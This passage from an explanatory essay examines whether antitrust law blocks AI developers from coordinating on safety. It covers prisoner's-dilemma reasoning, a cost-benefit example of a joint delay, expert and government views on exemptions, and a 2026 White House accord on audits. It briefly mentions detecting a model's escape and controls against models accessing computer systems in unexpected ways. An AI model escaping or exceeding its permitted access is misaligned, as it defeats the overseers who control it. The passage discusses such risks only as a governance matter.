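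Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing in the essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported three days later that OpenAI was already working with both rivals on safety.

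Conversations might be enough if each developer would be careful as long as the others were. Talking could let them move together, and a narrow waiver might solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each would carry on as before even after talking. They would need a binding agreement with monitoring and penalties, which looks much more like a cartel and would require a broader waiver.

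Suppose a joint three-month delay denies 20 million subscribers a better model worth an extra $10 a month to each, at a cost of $600 million. If it also reduces the chance of a $10 trillion accident by one in ten thousand, the expected benefit is $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile for society, though perhaps not for subscribers, since most of the benefit goes to other people. A court would have to decide whether to count the benefit to those people, and nobody can measure the one-in-ten-thousand reduction in risk.

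For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. One antitrust expert said that weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit is beyond the competition agencies' expertise and arguably contrary to a Supreme Court decision. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells firms how it views a plan before they carry it out. Another respondent warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition.

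The antitrust risk depends heavily on the form of cooperation. Two developers that share a method for detecting a model's escape can still compete to release the next model, but agreeing on a release date would end that competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating. An article in Lawfare proposes legal protection for cooperation on safety, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It also suggests guidance stating that courts will judge genuine safety research by its effects instead of condemning it automatically. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the antitrust agencies are updating their guidelines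 on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, which gives them an opportunity to include such guidance.

Other lawyers and critics doubt that developers need new protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing law already allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

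The American government has also been unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

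An exemption alone would give the leading developers little protection from competition, because a joint slowdown gives others time to catch up. Safety rules alone could burden newcomers, but the leaders would still have to compete with each other. With both, the leaders could avoid much of both kinds of competition. Developers who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also need both, because one that binds only the leaders may achieve little.

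### Audits under the White House accord

The White House has chosen a milder approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

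The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

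Because the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, it carries little risk of a cartel but also relieves little pressure directly. Its main value could be information. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards depends on strong evidence that they are all careful. Audits could supply that evidence if competitors learned the results and the auditors applied comparable standards. If each company writes its own standard, all six could pass their audits while taking different levels of care.

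Audits help less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that sees its rivals being careful may try to overtake them. Without penalties, the accord relies on the companies' reputations and on the chance that the government will impose something stricter.

It also leaves out rivals, including Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers. If the six signatories went further and agreed to a long pause, a careless outsider could overtake them and raise the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier example of two developers. But if the outsiders were two years behind, a three-month pause would add little to that risk.
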